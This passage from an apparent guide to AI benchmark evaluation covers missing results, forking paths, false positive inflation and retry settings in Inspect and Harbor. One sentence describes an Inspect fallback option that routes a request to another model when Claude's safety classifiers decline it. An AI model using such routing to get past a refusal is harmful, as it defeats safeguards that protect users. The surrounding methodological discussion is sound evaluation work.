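The last two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out within two days of each other in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score 0.4 points higher than the one in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), which notes that OpenAI's scores cover only 477 of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 solved about 357 of those 477. To beat Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500, it needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 omitted tasks. At its usual rate it would have solved 17, so a difference of one or two tasks could change which model comes first. The ranking would be uncertain even with all 500 results, because each company used its own harness and scores on this benchmark can vary by more than 2 points from run to run.

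When a rival has completed every task, missing results can reverse a lead smaller than the leader's missing share multiplied by its score. For GPT-5, that is 0.046 × 74.9, or about 3.4 points. Leads have since become much smaller. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the top three models at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% on all 500 tasks, so first and second place are three tasks apart, and second and third are one task apart. Leaving out even 11 tasks, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could change that order. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. OpenAI has also dropped it and gives its reasons in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

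### Comparing systems that completed different tasks

When two systems are missing different tasks, their headline scores cover different sets of tasks. In the running example, the agent solved 60% of the 160 tasks it completed. The other model solved 65% of those 160 tasks and 40% of the remaining 40, which is 60% of all 200. The two headline scores are equal, but the other model leads by 5 points on the 160 tasks that both completed. To match it on all 200, the agent would have to solve 24 of its 40 missing tasks, of which the other model solved 16.

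Comparing systems only on the tasks they all completed, the shared subset, removes this unfairness. *SlopBench* did this for its eighteen models. But the shared subset shrinks with each new system. If ten systems are each missing a random 5% of the tasks, only about 60% remain. The older systems' scores also change whenever a new system is missing a task that all the others completed. And if hard tasks are the ones that time out, the shared subset consists mostly of easier tasks, on which a strong system has less chance to pull ahead.

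Bounds cover every task in the target set, including those with missing results. If both systems are missing results, the worst case for the leader is that it failed all its missing tasks and its rival solved all of its own. The evaluator can also find the combinations of success rates on the missing tasks that would erase the lead. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes such "two-way" tipping-point analyses, which vary the assumptions about missing patients in both groups of a trial. According to *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis*, a result is more fragile when the effect is small or when more data are missing from the group receiving the new treatment. The second condition is common in AI evaluation because provider errors affect the newest models most.

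Missing results weaken a comparison less when both models are missing the same tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 and o3 on the same 477 of 500 tasks. GPT-5 solved 74.9% of them and o3 solved 69.1%. Even if o3 could solve all 23 omitted tasks and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still lead, about 71.5% to 70.5%.

When there are many systems and many gaps, an evaluator may prefer to fill in the missing ranks. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, propose a way to do this because they consider dropping tasks a source of bias. For each task, their method orders the systems that have scores, then considers every complete ranking consistent with that order. Suppose system A beat system B, and system C has no score. C could be first, second or third, so it finishes above A in one of the three rankings and above B in two. C therefore gets a third of a point against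 A and two thirds against B, for a total of 1. A gets 1 point for beating B and two thirds against C, for a total of 1.67, and B gets a third against C, or 0.33. The method adds up these points over all tasks and ranks the systems by their totals. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each position on a ballot.

Himmi and colleagues tested their method by randomly deleting scores from real benchmarks and checking how well the new ranking matched the original. With between 5% and 40% of the scores deleted, their method's rank correlation with the original was more than 10 points higher than that of the common practice of averaging whatever scores are available.

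But the method treats every position as equally likely for a system with no score. It therefore assumes that a missing score is unrelated to how well the system would have done, and it ignores the system's record on other tasks. On average, the missing system lands in the middle, as C did. A strong system that loses its connection is therefore ranked too low, and agents that time out on tasks they would have failed are ranked too high. Tests that delete scores at random cannot reveal this problem. The method also produces only a ranking, so it can't support a claim such as "more than half".

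### When the missing results do not matter

If a conclusion holds at both bounds, no outcome of the missing runs could change it, so the missing results don't require a rerun or a narrower claim. OpenAI's ranking of GPT-5 above o3 holds at both bounds. *The hierarchy of evidence*, a guide for clinicians, applies the same standard to drug trials, where a treatment effect is more convincing if it remains in the worst case.

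In the running example, a claim that the agent solves more than 45% of the 200 tasks holds at both bounds, 48% and 68%. For a claim about similar tasks in general, the evaluator should use the wider range of 41% to 74% and claim something like "more than 40%". A claim of more than 70% of the 200 fails at both bounds, and retrying the missing runs could not make it true. The planned claim of more than half holds at 68% but fails at 48%, so the evaluator, who has already seen the 60% result, still has to choose between doing more runs and making a weaker claim.

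## How choosing after seeing the results biases the conclusion

An evaluator who has seen the 60% score has a reason not to rerun the 40 missing tasks. The claim of "more than half" has a p-value of 0.7% on the 160 completed tasks, and a rerun would put that result at risk. If the score had been 52%, the same evaluator would probably have thought the missing tasks too important to leave out. Either decision can be sensible and honest, but the decision to rerun then depends on the score, so the 5% false positive rate is no longer guaranteed.

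### One test that could have been another

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes four ways of testing a hypothesis. In its notation, *y* is the data and *T* is the test statistic, the number an analyst calculates from the data to carry out the test. φ stands for the analyst's choices, including which data to exclude. For our evaluator, φ is the choice between rerunning the missing tasks and narrowing the claim.

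| Procedure | Notation | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed test | T(y) | Tests the score on all 200 tasks, with no choices to make |
| A test chosen in advance | T(y; φ) | Decides before the run to rerun any missing tasks, and does so whatever the score |
| A single test that depends on the data | T(y; φ(y)) | Sees 60% and narrows, but would have rerun after seeing 52% |
| Fishing | T(y; φbest(y)) | Tries several analyses and reports the best |

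Gelman and Loken believe that the researchers they criticise usually ran a single test that depended on the data. Those researchers tend to hear an accusation of fishing and reply that they ran only one test. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they would have run the same test on different data. The same is true of an evaluator who narrows the claim after seeing 60%, even if they never thought of trying anything else.

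A p-value depends on results that did not occur, and to calculate it the evaluator has to assume something about how they would have analysed those results. Judging evaluators by what they would have done with different results is therefore not as unfair as it may seem.

Two psychology studies from 2013 show how natural the choices can feel. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days and reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Durante and colleagues, who studied fertility and voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both studies found significant results and appeared in the same journal. Beall and Tracy said that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but argue that the hypothesis did not determine which days to compare, which women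 to exclude or whether to combine red with pink. Other choices would have seemed just as obvious if the data had been different.

Both of our evaluator's options are on Gelman and Loken's list of forking paths. Narrowing is a rule about which data to exclude, and rerunning resembles gathering another sample when a result falls just short of significance. This holds even if the evaluator thinks of them as data cleaning. When a student suggested separating choices in data processing from choices in analysis, Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, replied that the two are not much different. Dropping timeouts from the denominator after seeing the score is therefore as much a forking path as choosing a different statistical test.

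An evaluator can check for this bias by asking what they would have done if the score had been 45%, 52% or 70%. If the answers differ, the choice of analysis depends on the data. But these answers are not very reliable once the evaluator knows the score, which is one reason to write down the rule for rerunning or narrowing the claim before the run.

### The cost of narrowing or rerunning

Suppose an agent solves exactly half of all tasks of a certain kind, so the claim that it solves "more than half" is false. A random half of its runs finish. If the result on those runs is significant, the evaluator narrows the claim to them. Otherwise, the evaluator reruns the rest and tests all the data. This policy allows two chances to get a significant result, even when the evaluator narrows the claim and runs only one test.

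Each test on its own gives a false positive 5% of the time. Adding the two rates gives 10%, but this counts twice the cases in which both tests would be significant. If the tests were independent, that would happen 0.25% of the time. In fact the full data include the completed half, so the two results tend to agree. Their correlation is the square root of one half, or about 0.71, and at that correlation both tests are significant about 1.7% of the time:

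> false positive rate = 5% + 5% − 1.7% = 8.3%

This figure is for two-sided tests, which also count a significantly low score as a finding. For a one-sided test, such as a test of "more than half", the rate is 8.0%.

The false positive rate rises less in the running example because the 40 missing tasks add little to the 160 completed ones. To reach significance, the agent needs 91 successes out of 160, or 113 out of 200 after the missing tasks are rerun. If its true success rate on such tasks is 50% and the missing runs failed by chance, it will reach 91 in about 4.8% of evaluations. The option to rerun raises the false positive rate to about 6.0%.

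Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (*False-Positive Psychology*, 2011) simulated a similar policy on 15,000 random datasets with no real effect, each comparing two groups of 20 observations. If the first test was not significant, they added 10 observations to each group and tested again. They got a false positive in 7.7% of the datasets. This is a little lower than 8.3% because the first test already used two thirds of the final data, so the second test was less likely to come out differently.

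The false positive rate keeps rising with more tests. *Data peeking without p-hacking* (Lakens, 2014) gives a rate of 10.7% for three tests on growing data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* puts it at nearly 20% for ten tests. Simmons and colleagues also simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group and tests after every additional one, up to 50. That researcher gets a false positive 22% of the time. Lakens points out in *Error control* that the rate would reach 100% with unlimited data.

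These figures matter for AI evaluation because a failed run is often easy to repeat. An evaluator who retries the missing runs in batches and checks the score after each batch may test the claim five or ten times while thinking of it as one evaluation. Repeated checks are acceptable if the evaluator uses a stricter threshold designed for them, as clinical trials do.

### Choosing among several boundaries

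So far the evaluator has had only one way to narrow the claim. In practice there are usually several, such as keeping one category of tasks, only the short tasks, or only those that ran on a particular host. Suppose there are five boundaries with no tasks in common, and the evaluator keeps whichever one supports the claim. If the agent is no better than half on any of them, the chance that at least one gives a significant result is:

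> 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

Here 0.95 is the chance that a single test correctly finds nothing, and 0.95⁵ is the chance that all five do. Looking at a table of scores by category and testing only the category that stands out has nearly the same effect as running all five tests.

Choosing this way also inflates the score. Suppose the 160 completed tasks fall into five categories of 32, and the agent solves half the tasks in each category in the long run. By chance alone, its best category will score about 60% on average. An ordinary confidence interval around that 60% would be centred too high, because the usual formula doesn't adjust for picking the best of five categories.

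Choosing between overlapping boundaries after seeing the results raises the false positive rate less, because a lucky result on a shared task raises the score for both groups of tasks. Under the null hypothesis, the correlation between two groups' scores is the number of shared tasks divided by the square root of the product of the group sizes. The table shows how this correlation affects the false positive rate for two groups of equal size.

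| Tasks in common | Chance that at least one two-sided test is significant |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| Half | 9.1% |
| 90% | 7.0% |
| All | 5.0% |

Overlap between the boundaries helps much only when it is large. If the evaluator chooses among five boundaries, each containing the previous one plus another fifth of the tasks, the rate is about 14% rather than 23%.

Simmons and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a researcher who ran three experimental conditions and could drop one. The researcher could run four tests, three comparing pairs of conditions and one checking for a trend across all three. Four independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 18.5% of the time, but these tests shared data, so the rate was 12.6%. When the researcher could also add observations, choose between outcome measures and adjust for gender, the rate rose to 61%.

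To show that this can happen with real data, they tested whether listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students younger. Among 20 students, those who heard the song were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard another song, after adjustment for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040). Without the adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

### How much choice an AI experiment allows

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the choices open to researchers who run behavioural experiments on language models, including whether to retry, exclude or fill in refused answers, and when to query a failed response again. Repeating such an experiment can cost pennies and take seconds, whereas the cost of recruiting and paying human participants limits how many versions of a study anyone can try.

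Vaccaro demonstrated the effect with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned beforehand to pull later estimates towards it. She created 2,430 versions of the experiment from every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. For each version she calculated an anchoring index, which is zero when there is no anchoring and typically between 0.3 and 0.6 for people. The index ranged from strongly negative, meaning the models' estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

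A researcher could therefore have found strong anchoring, none at all, or the reverse. They could even have picked three models from different companies that all showed the effect and presented this as evidence that the finding was robust.

The range overstates how much an evaluator could change a benchmark score by rerunning or narrowing. The 2,430 results differ partly because of arbitrary choices, but they may also reflect real differences in how models respond to anchors, and in how the same model responds on different questions. Only the rule for outliers concerns which results to keep after the experiment. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and notes that ordinary benchmarks leave less room for choice because they have fixed tasks and standard measures.

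Basing a broad claim on a selected part of the results is also a danger after a partial failure. An evaluator who narrows a claim to three task categories and reports that the agent passed in all three may have chosen them from ten.

### When more data do little harm

A higher false positive rate does not always make positive findings less trustworthy. Extra data also make it easier to detect a real effect, so the number of correct findings rises along with the number of false ones. Lakens uses the *positive predictive value* to compare them:

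> positive predictive value = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

In his example, researchers run 200 studies, half of which test a real effect. Each study has 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. They can expect 80 true positives and 5 false ones, so about 94% of their positive findings are correct.

We can use the same formula to compare policies for handling a partial failure. The table below assumes that half of the claims are true and that the completed runs are a random half of the data. The first column gives the power of a test on that half. The other columns give the share of positive findings that are correct under four policies: stopping after this test, rerunning only after a near miss (a p-value between 5% and 10%), rerunning after any non-significant result, and always rerunning and testing once on the full data. All tests use a 5%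 significance threshold.

| Power of the first test | Stop after the first test | Rerun after a near miss | Rerun after any miss | Always rerun, test once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| 80% | 94% | 94% | 92% | 95% |

Rerunning after a near miss raises the false positive rate only from 5% to 5.8%, and positive findings remain about as trustworthy as before. Rerunning after any miss also does no harm when the first test has 50% power or less. At 50% power, it raises the chance of detecting a real effect from 50% to 81%, roughly the same proportional increase as the rise in false positives from 5% to 8.3%. At 80% power, the first test misses fewer real effects, so the extra false positives matter more. The share of claims that are true affects all the percentages, but not which policy does better in each row.

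These results depend on the evaluator adding only one extra round and on the runs having failed by chance. An evaluator who keeps adding data until the result is significant will eventually get a positive finding for every false claim.

If the evaluator has the resources to complete the target set, the best policy is to rerun whether or not the first score is good, then test once on all the data. This holds whatever the power of the first test. Rerunning only after a disappointing result looks harmless mainly in comparison with giving up after a weak test.

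### Does only the actual test matter?

The psychologist Mark Rubin (2017) argues in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem* that forking paths matter only in the Neyman-Pearson approach to statistics, which judges a test by how often it would give a wrong answer over a long series of repetitions. In Ronald Fisher's approach, a p-value measures the evidence in the present sample, so an analyst has to account only for tests actually carried out on it. Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior (a statement of how plausible each possible answer was beforehand), also doesn't depend on what the analyst would have done with other data.

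Mark Rubin accepts that forks in an analysis are a problem within the Neyman-Pearson approach. He calculates that three forks, which allow eight possible tests, raise the false positive rate from 5% to 33.66%. This is 1 − 0.95⁸, the chance that at least one of eight independent tests would give a false positive. But someone who runs only one of the eight would reach that rate only if they always ended up with a significant test when there was one, so the figure is better treated as a ceiling.

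The amount of bias depends on what decides between rerunning and narrowing. Mark Rubin separates "result-biased" rules, under which the analyst keeps testing until a result is significant, from "result-neutral" ones. A result-neutral rule for a partial failure would be to rerun if more than 10% of the tasks are missing, and otherwise to narrow. He would count this as two potential tests, but if random server faults determine how many tasks are missing, each branch has a 5% false positive rate, and so does the rule as a whole. Narrowing only when the completed tasks support the claim is result-biased, because the score itself decides whether to narrow.

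Fisher's approach helps an evaluator who narrows the claim after one significant test. It doesn't help an evaluator who reruns after a test fails, because that evaluator has actually tested the claim twice, not just hypothetically.

Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, defends this second evaluator as well. He argues that an error rate applies to the claim a researcher reports, whatever other tests they ran. His example is someone who throws a 20-sided die until it shows an 8. If this happens on the twentieth throw, the chance of an 8 on that throw was still 5%, although the chance of at least one 8 in 20 throws is 64%. He also argues that testing for a gender difference in several European countries and reporting only the result for France may bias a claim about Europe, but not a claim about France.

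The France example supports keeping a narrowed claim narrow. An evaluator who reports the agent's best category may describe that category, but not the whole target set. However, the argument gives little protection to someone who reads only the reported result and wants to know how often such reports are wrong. With five independent boundaries, a false claim will appear in up to 23% of evaluations, even if each test has an error rate of 5%. The score for the chosen category is also too high on average. Rubin accepts that selective reporting can mislead readers about the wider theory and recommends open data to counter it, but he does not regard this as a higher error rate. The policy's error rate seems more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an evaluation.

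Gelman and Loken consider a similar defence, in which a researcher admits that they would have analysed different data differently and says, in effect, "we found what we found". They are sympathetic, but point out that the researcher can then no longer use the p-value to argue that such a result would be rare if there were no real effect.

A Bayesian analysis is an alternative, but it requires a reasonable prior and has to use all the data. Gelman and Loken give the example of an experiment in which students guessed the future position of erotic pictures and were right 53.1% of the time. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the students could do better than chance is more than 99%. Gelman and Loken consider that prior inappropriate for a claim of extrasensory perception, because earlier attempts to demonstrate it failed. Similarly, a Bayesian evaluator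 reporting the agent's best category has to account for the other categories, which would usually pull the estimate down towards the overall average.

### When the missing tasks are harder

This assumes that the missing tasks are no different from the completed ones. If the missing tasks are harder, the choice between narrowing and rerunning can matter far more than the number of tests.

Suppose that 80% of tasks finish and the agent solves 57.5% of them, but it would solve only 20% of the tasks that time out. Its overall success rate is then 0.80 × 57.5% + 0.20 × 20% = 50%, so the claim that it solves more than half of all tasks is false. The table shows how likely an evaluator with 160 completed and 40 missing tasks is to announce "more than half" anyway, if a rerun would recover all the missing results.

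| Policy | Chance of announcing "more than half" |
|---|---|
| Narrow if the completed tasks give p below 5%, otherwise rerun and test again | 59% |
| The same, with a stricter threshold of 2.5% for each test | 47% |
| Always rerun the missing tasks and test all 200 once at 5% | 3% |

Almost all of the 59% comes from narrowing. An agent that falls short of 91 successes on the completed tasks would need at least 23 more from the 40 hard ones, which is extremely unlikely at a success rate of 20%. The stricter threshold, which Mark Rubin suggests for a single fork, does little here because the completed tasks provide good evidence for a different and true claim, that the agent solves more than half of the tasks that finish. The announcement becomes false when the evaluator or a reader applies it to the whole target set.

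Fisher's approach doesn't solve this problem, because the p-value is still based only on the tasks that return a score. A Bayesian analysis doesn't solve it either, unless it includes a judgement about the missing tasks.

When an evaluator sees 60% and decides not to rerun, the decision depends only on recorded results. A Bayesian analysis can then account for why the 40 results are missing, as with data missing at random. But if the runs originally timed out because the agent was failing, their absence depends on scores that nobody has seen. Mark Rubin's argument can excuse the evaluator's choice, but it does not apply to the timeouts.

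In the running example, the same 96 successes on 160 completed tasks can give very different probabilities that the claim about all 200 is true, depending on the prior. The claim is true only if the agent would solve at least 5 of the 40 missing tasks. This is almost certain if the evaluator assumes that the agent would do about as well on them as on the completed tasks. If every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible for the missing tasks, the probability is 88%. It drops to 40% if the equally plausible rates run only from 0% to 20%, a range that includes Grok 4.7's success rate on its recovered puzzles.

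## Rerunning failed runs

An evaluator who decides to rerun can retry only the 40 runs that failed, repeat all 200, or repair the setup and then repeat all 200. Retrying only the failed runs requires the fewest runs, and it is enough if the fault was brief and unrelated to how the runs were going. After other faults, it can unintentionally raise the score.

### Which runs to repeat

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, about 1,000 runs should in theory take roughly a day. But METR often has to restart because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

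Rerunning only the affected runs works well when the evaluator knows exactly which ones they are. Otherwise it is safer to repeat everything. For example, an overloaded host that dropped 40 connections may also have cut short some of the answers it returned, and the scorer would have marked those wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) covers a similar problem in drug laboratories, when an instrument fails partway through a day's tests. It recommends that the laboratory use none of the data from the suspect period, and find the cause before deciding whether to trust earlier data. For an evaluation, this would mean setting aside every run from the hours when the host was failing, including the successful ones.

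After a repair, evaluators should repeat the runs that the repair could have changed. Terminal-Bench builds this rule into its version numbers. The first number changes when something on the agent's side changes, such as the prompts, tools or computing resources, and evaluators then have to rerun. The second changes when only the scoring changes, so evaluators can rescore the stored work. The third changes for updates such as new documentation, and old results still stand. Version 4.0 required a rerun because it changed the resources and removed eight tasks. When a repair affects only one task, an evaluator could rerun just that task, but should repeat its successful runs as well as its failed ones, because repeating only the failures can raise the score but not lower it.

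To combine retried runs with earlier ones, the evaluator has to keep the model version, prompts, harness, tools, limits and scorer the same. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone can change scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax found a gap of 23 percentage points between two ways of calling its model on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user. Sending fewer requests at once is usually harmless, though, and often fixes the rate-limit errors that made the retry necessary.

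A retry can even change which model answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes an optional Inspect setting that passes a request to another model when a Claude model's safety classifiers decline it. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer in place of Claude Fable 5. Inspect records each substitution, but the resulting score is for the two models combined. Without the setting, the refusal would typically score zero.

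### How retries raise a score

Suppose that on one task the agent succeeds with probability 0.2, gives a wrong answer with probability 0.3 and ends in an error with probability 0.5. If errors count as failures, its success rate is 20%. If the evaluator retries after each error, up to *r* times, the rate becomes:

> 0.2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5ʳ)

Each term is the chance that every earlier attempt ended in an error and the next one succeeded. One retry gives a success rate of 30%, two give 35% and three give 37.5%. With unlimited retries the rate approaches 0.2 / (1 − 0.5), or 40%, which is the success rate among runs that finish.

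The 40% is the right answer if faulty equipment caused the errors at random. If a host drops half of all connections, whatever the agent is doing, the interrupted runs would have succeeded as often as the others, and retries replace the lost results.

It is wrong if the agent caused the errors, for example by using up the machine's memory or deleting a file it needed. Anyone using the agent would have hit the same crash, so the agent's success rate is 20%. Retrying only after crashes favours an agent that crashes over one that finishes with a wrong answer. However, if the product being tested restarts itself after a crash, those restarts are part of the system, and with three of them 37.5% is a fair score.

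An equipment fault can also make 40% too high. Let *v* be the rate at which the interrupted runs would have succeeded if they had been able to finish. The true success rate is then:

> 0.2 + 0.5 × *v*

This equals 40% only if *v* is also 40%. Suppose the connection fails after ten minutes, and runs last this long mostly when the agent is struggling, so *v* is 10%. The true rate is 25%, but unlimited retries still give 40%, because the evaluator keeps replacing long runs until a short one finishes. ARC Prize had connections like this when it tested o3, and retrying over them would have favoured quick attempts.

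Removing the ten-minute limit only for the retries doesn't fully solve the problem. A fresh attempt without the limit succeeds 25% of the time, so the combined rate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 32.5%. This is still too high because the agent keeps its quick successes and gets a new attempt in place of each long run. The evaluator could instead repeat every run without the limit, or continue the interrupted runs from where they stopped. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect eval-set* lists an option that saves an agent's state at intervals, by default every 500,000 tokens, so that a retry can resume from there.

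Retrying also gives a different score over a whole target set than leaving errors out of the denominator. Suppose 100 tasks behave like the one above, and on another 100 the agent never hits an error and solves 70%. Without retries, an average of 150 runs finish and 90 succeed, so leaving out errors gives a score of 60%. With unlimited retries, the agent solves an average of 40 tasks in the first group and 70 in the second, which is 55% of all 200. As with the short and long tasks earlier, the completed subset contains too few of the harder tasks, and retrying adds the missing ones.

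Retrying wrong answers as well as errors would raise the score much further. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, ten times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. On average it solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt, but it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. If an agent crashes whenever it gets into difficulty and every crash is retried, its score will move from the single-attempt rate towards the rate for solving a task at least once in five attempts.

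### Error settings in Inspect

Most evaluators set options in their software rather than working out a retry policy for each task. Each option builds in an assumption about the missing results. Inspect has five relevant options.

| Setting | What Inspect does | What the score assumes |
|---|---|---|
| `fail_on_error` | Stops at the first error, or tolerates a chosen number or share and leaves those tasks out | The tasks left out would have scored like the rest |
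| `retry_on_error` | Repeats a task after an error, up to a chosen number of times | Interrupted runs would have gone like completed runs of the same task |
| `eval-retry` | Keeps completed tasks and runs the others again | Conditions have not changed since the first run |
| `score_on_error` | Scores whatever the agent had done before the error | The error is part of the agent's result |
| `incomplete-action`, set to "error" | Closes a crashed evaluation without repeating the tasks in progress | The unfinished tasks can be left out without changing the conclusion |

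By default, `fail_on_error` stops the evaluation at the first error. UK AISI gives the example of a threshold of 0.1, which lets an evaluation continue until more than 10% of its tasks have errors. Our running example, with 20% missing, would fail if the missing runs were all errors. A threshold does not make the missing results random, but it limits their effect, because the worst-case bounds are at most 10 points apart when at most 10% of the tasks are missing. However, it covers only errors, and UK AISI explains that an unreadable verdict from a grader model neither counts as an error nor triggers a retry.

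`retry_on_error` is off by default. UK AISI warns that it can cause "distribution shift". If a bug in the agent makes it crash on certain kinds of input, the agent gets more attempts at those inputs than at others. The documentation recommends checking afterwards that the results of retried tasks do not differ significantly from the rest, and Inspect records the original errors so that evaluators can do this.

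The check can miss the problem if the retried tasks are harder than average, because the extra attempts may only raise their scores to near the average. A task that rose from 20% to 37.5% would not stand out among tasks averaging 40%. The evaluator can learn more by calculating the score twice, once with the retried results and once with every first-attempt error counted as a failure. If the conclusion holds both ways, it doesn't matter much whether the agent caused the errors, but otherwise the evaluator has to read the logs to find out.

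A retry also repeats the whole task, including the agent's work, even if the fault was in the grader's connection. An agent that had already given a wrong answer may therefore get another chance. Scoring the stored answer again avoids this.

The risk with `eval-retry` is that something has changed between the two sessions. The command runs the task file named in the original log, so if someone has since edited that file, the edit applies only to the retried tasks. A related command automates retries for several benchmarks at once. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Eval Sets*, it makes up to ten retries by default, which in the example above would bring the score within a tenth of a point of 40%. It also deletes the logs of failed runs once a retry succeeds. An evaluator who wants to know why the runs failed should turn this off.

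Both commands have to match old results to the right tasks. If the tasks have no fixed identifiers and the evaluator's code shuffles them, Inspect could keep a result for the wrong task. Inspect does not reuse results if it detects its own shuffling function, but it cannot detect all other ways of shuffling.

`score_on_error` suits an evaluation in which a crash counts against the agent, but it takes effect only after any retries have run out. With three retries, the score in the example would still be 37.5%, so an evaluator who counts errors as the agent's failures has to leave retries off. The automated command can also rerun a task that ended in an error, even though Inspect has already scored it.

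The last setting applies when the whole evaluation process has died. Inspect normally reruns the tasks that were in progress, but if a few of them always hang, the crash could repeat forever. The evaluator can instead tell Inspect to record the in-progress tasks as errors and close the evaluation, and the log may then be marked "success". After a provider outage, this could make a nearly empty evaluation look finished. A second option, `incomplete-max`, guards against "silently completing a systemic failure", in UK AISI's words. If the evaluator sets it to 0.1 and more than 10% of the tasks were in progress, Inspect refuses to close the evaluation or, during automatic recovery, reruns those tasks. Inspect sets no limit by default.

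Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, is stricter about which errors it retries. By default, it retries none. If an evaluator turns retries on, Harbor still does not retry agent timeouts, safety refusals or failures in the scoring step unless configured to. This excludes some of the errors an agent is most likely to cause, though an agent that crashes its own container might still get a second attempt.

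### Rerunning only disappointing results

Scores also vary when every run finishes, which makes it tempting to rerun a complete evaluation that scored poorly. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points across full runs. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model produce the same output every time. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the run where the agent failed the task and "Let me check" in the run where it succeeded.

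Suppose an agent's score has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs. If scores are normally distributed, the higher of two is on average 0.564 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of five is 1.163 above it, according to a University of Washington table of normal order statistics. An evaluator who reports the better of two runs therefore overstates the agent's score by about 1.1 points on average, and one who reports the best of five overstates it by about 2.3. Bjarnason and colleagues found no significant departure from a normal distribution in 11 of the 12 configurations they tested.

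Few evaluators would knowingly report the best score from five runs of a benchmark, but rerunning once after a score that looks too low is easier to justify. The same assumptions give the average bias for several versions of this policy, where a "low" score is one below the agent's long-run average.

| Policy | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| Always run twice and report the average | 0 points |
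| Rerun after a low score and report the average of both | 0.4 |
| Rerun after a low score and report the new score | 0.8 |
| Rerun after a low score and report the better one | 1.0 |
| Always run twice and report the better one | 1.1 |
| Rerun until the score is above average | 1.6 |
| Always run five times and report the best | 2.3 |

An evaluator who always accepts the second score still overstates the result by 0.8 points, because reruns replace unlucky first scores but not lucky ones. Averaging the two scores halves this bias. To remove it, the evaluator has to choose the number of runs without regard to the first score. Testing the claim after each rerun also raises the false positive rate, which needs a separate correction.

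These biases are about as large as many of the improvements that evaluations are meant to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement requires nine runs per agent, and the same chance of detecting a 1-point improvement requires 36. If a developer reruns its own model after a low score but runs its competitor's model only once, part of any lead its model has will come from the extra run.

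Sometimes a fault does cause a low score. The FDA advises laboratories to invalidate a result when there is clear evidence of laboratory error, and not to blame the measurement without an investigation that establishes the cause. It also says analysts should not finish a test they already know is faulty just to see the result. Likewise, an evaluator who notices a broken container halfway through should stop and record the fault, before the score can influence the decision. Looking for faults after a good score is just as important. If the evaluator investigates only bad scores, the reported scores will be too high on average, even if every fault found is real.

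### Patching new runs into old results

Even a rerun made for good reasons can produce a misleading score if the setup has improved since the original runs. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to the harness, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified. The same models scored significantly higher after the upgrade. Epoch AI gave the new setup its own version number, 2.0.0, and re-evaluated key models. Its default graph now shows only results from that version onwards.

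Suppose an evaluator had instead used the better setup only to fill gaps, and that an agent would solve 60% of the tasks with the old setup and 70% with the new one. The agent has results for 160 tasks from the old setup, and the evaluator runs the missing 40 with the new one. If the original runs failed by chance, the combined score will be about 62%, which matches neither setup. An equally capable agent with no failed runs would still score 60% and appear 2 points worse. Filling gaps this way would therefore tend to inflate the scores of the newest models, which have the most provider errors.

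Some evaluation tools make this kind of patching easy. Mistral's *Retry failed records* describes a function that reruns only the failed items and inserts their results into the original run. In its example, 5 of 500 items failed, and repeating the whole evaluation would waste time and money. If a bug in the evaluator's code caused the failures, the evaluator can supply corrected code for the retry.

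Rerunning only the five failed runs is reasonable if the bug did nothing except stop them. But the same bug might also have cut off the end of some long questions without causing an error, which would make some of the 495 completed results wrong. For a simple question-and-answer test, the evaluator can check this without calling the model by generating all 500 prompts with the old and new code and comparing them. If the prompts for the completed items are identical, and nothing else has changed, rerunning only the five is safe. The comparison is harder with agents, because the repair may affect files or tools that the agent uses only later in a run.

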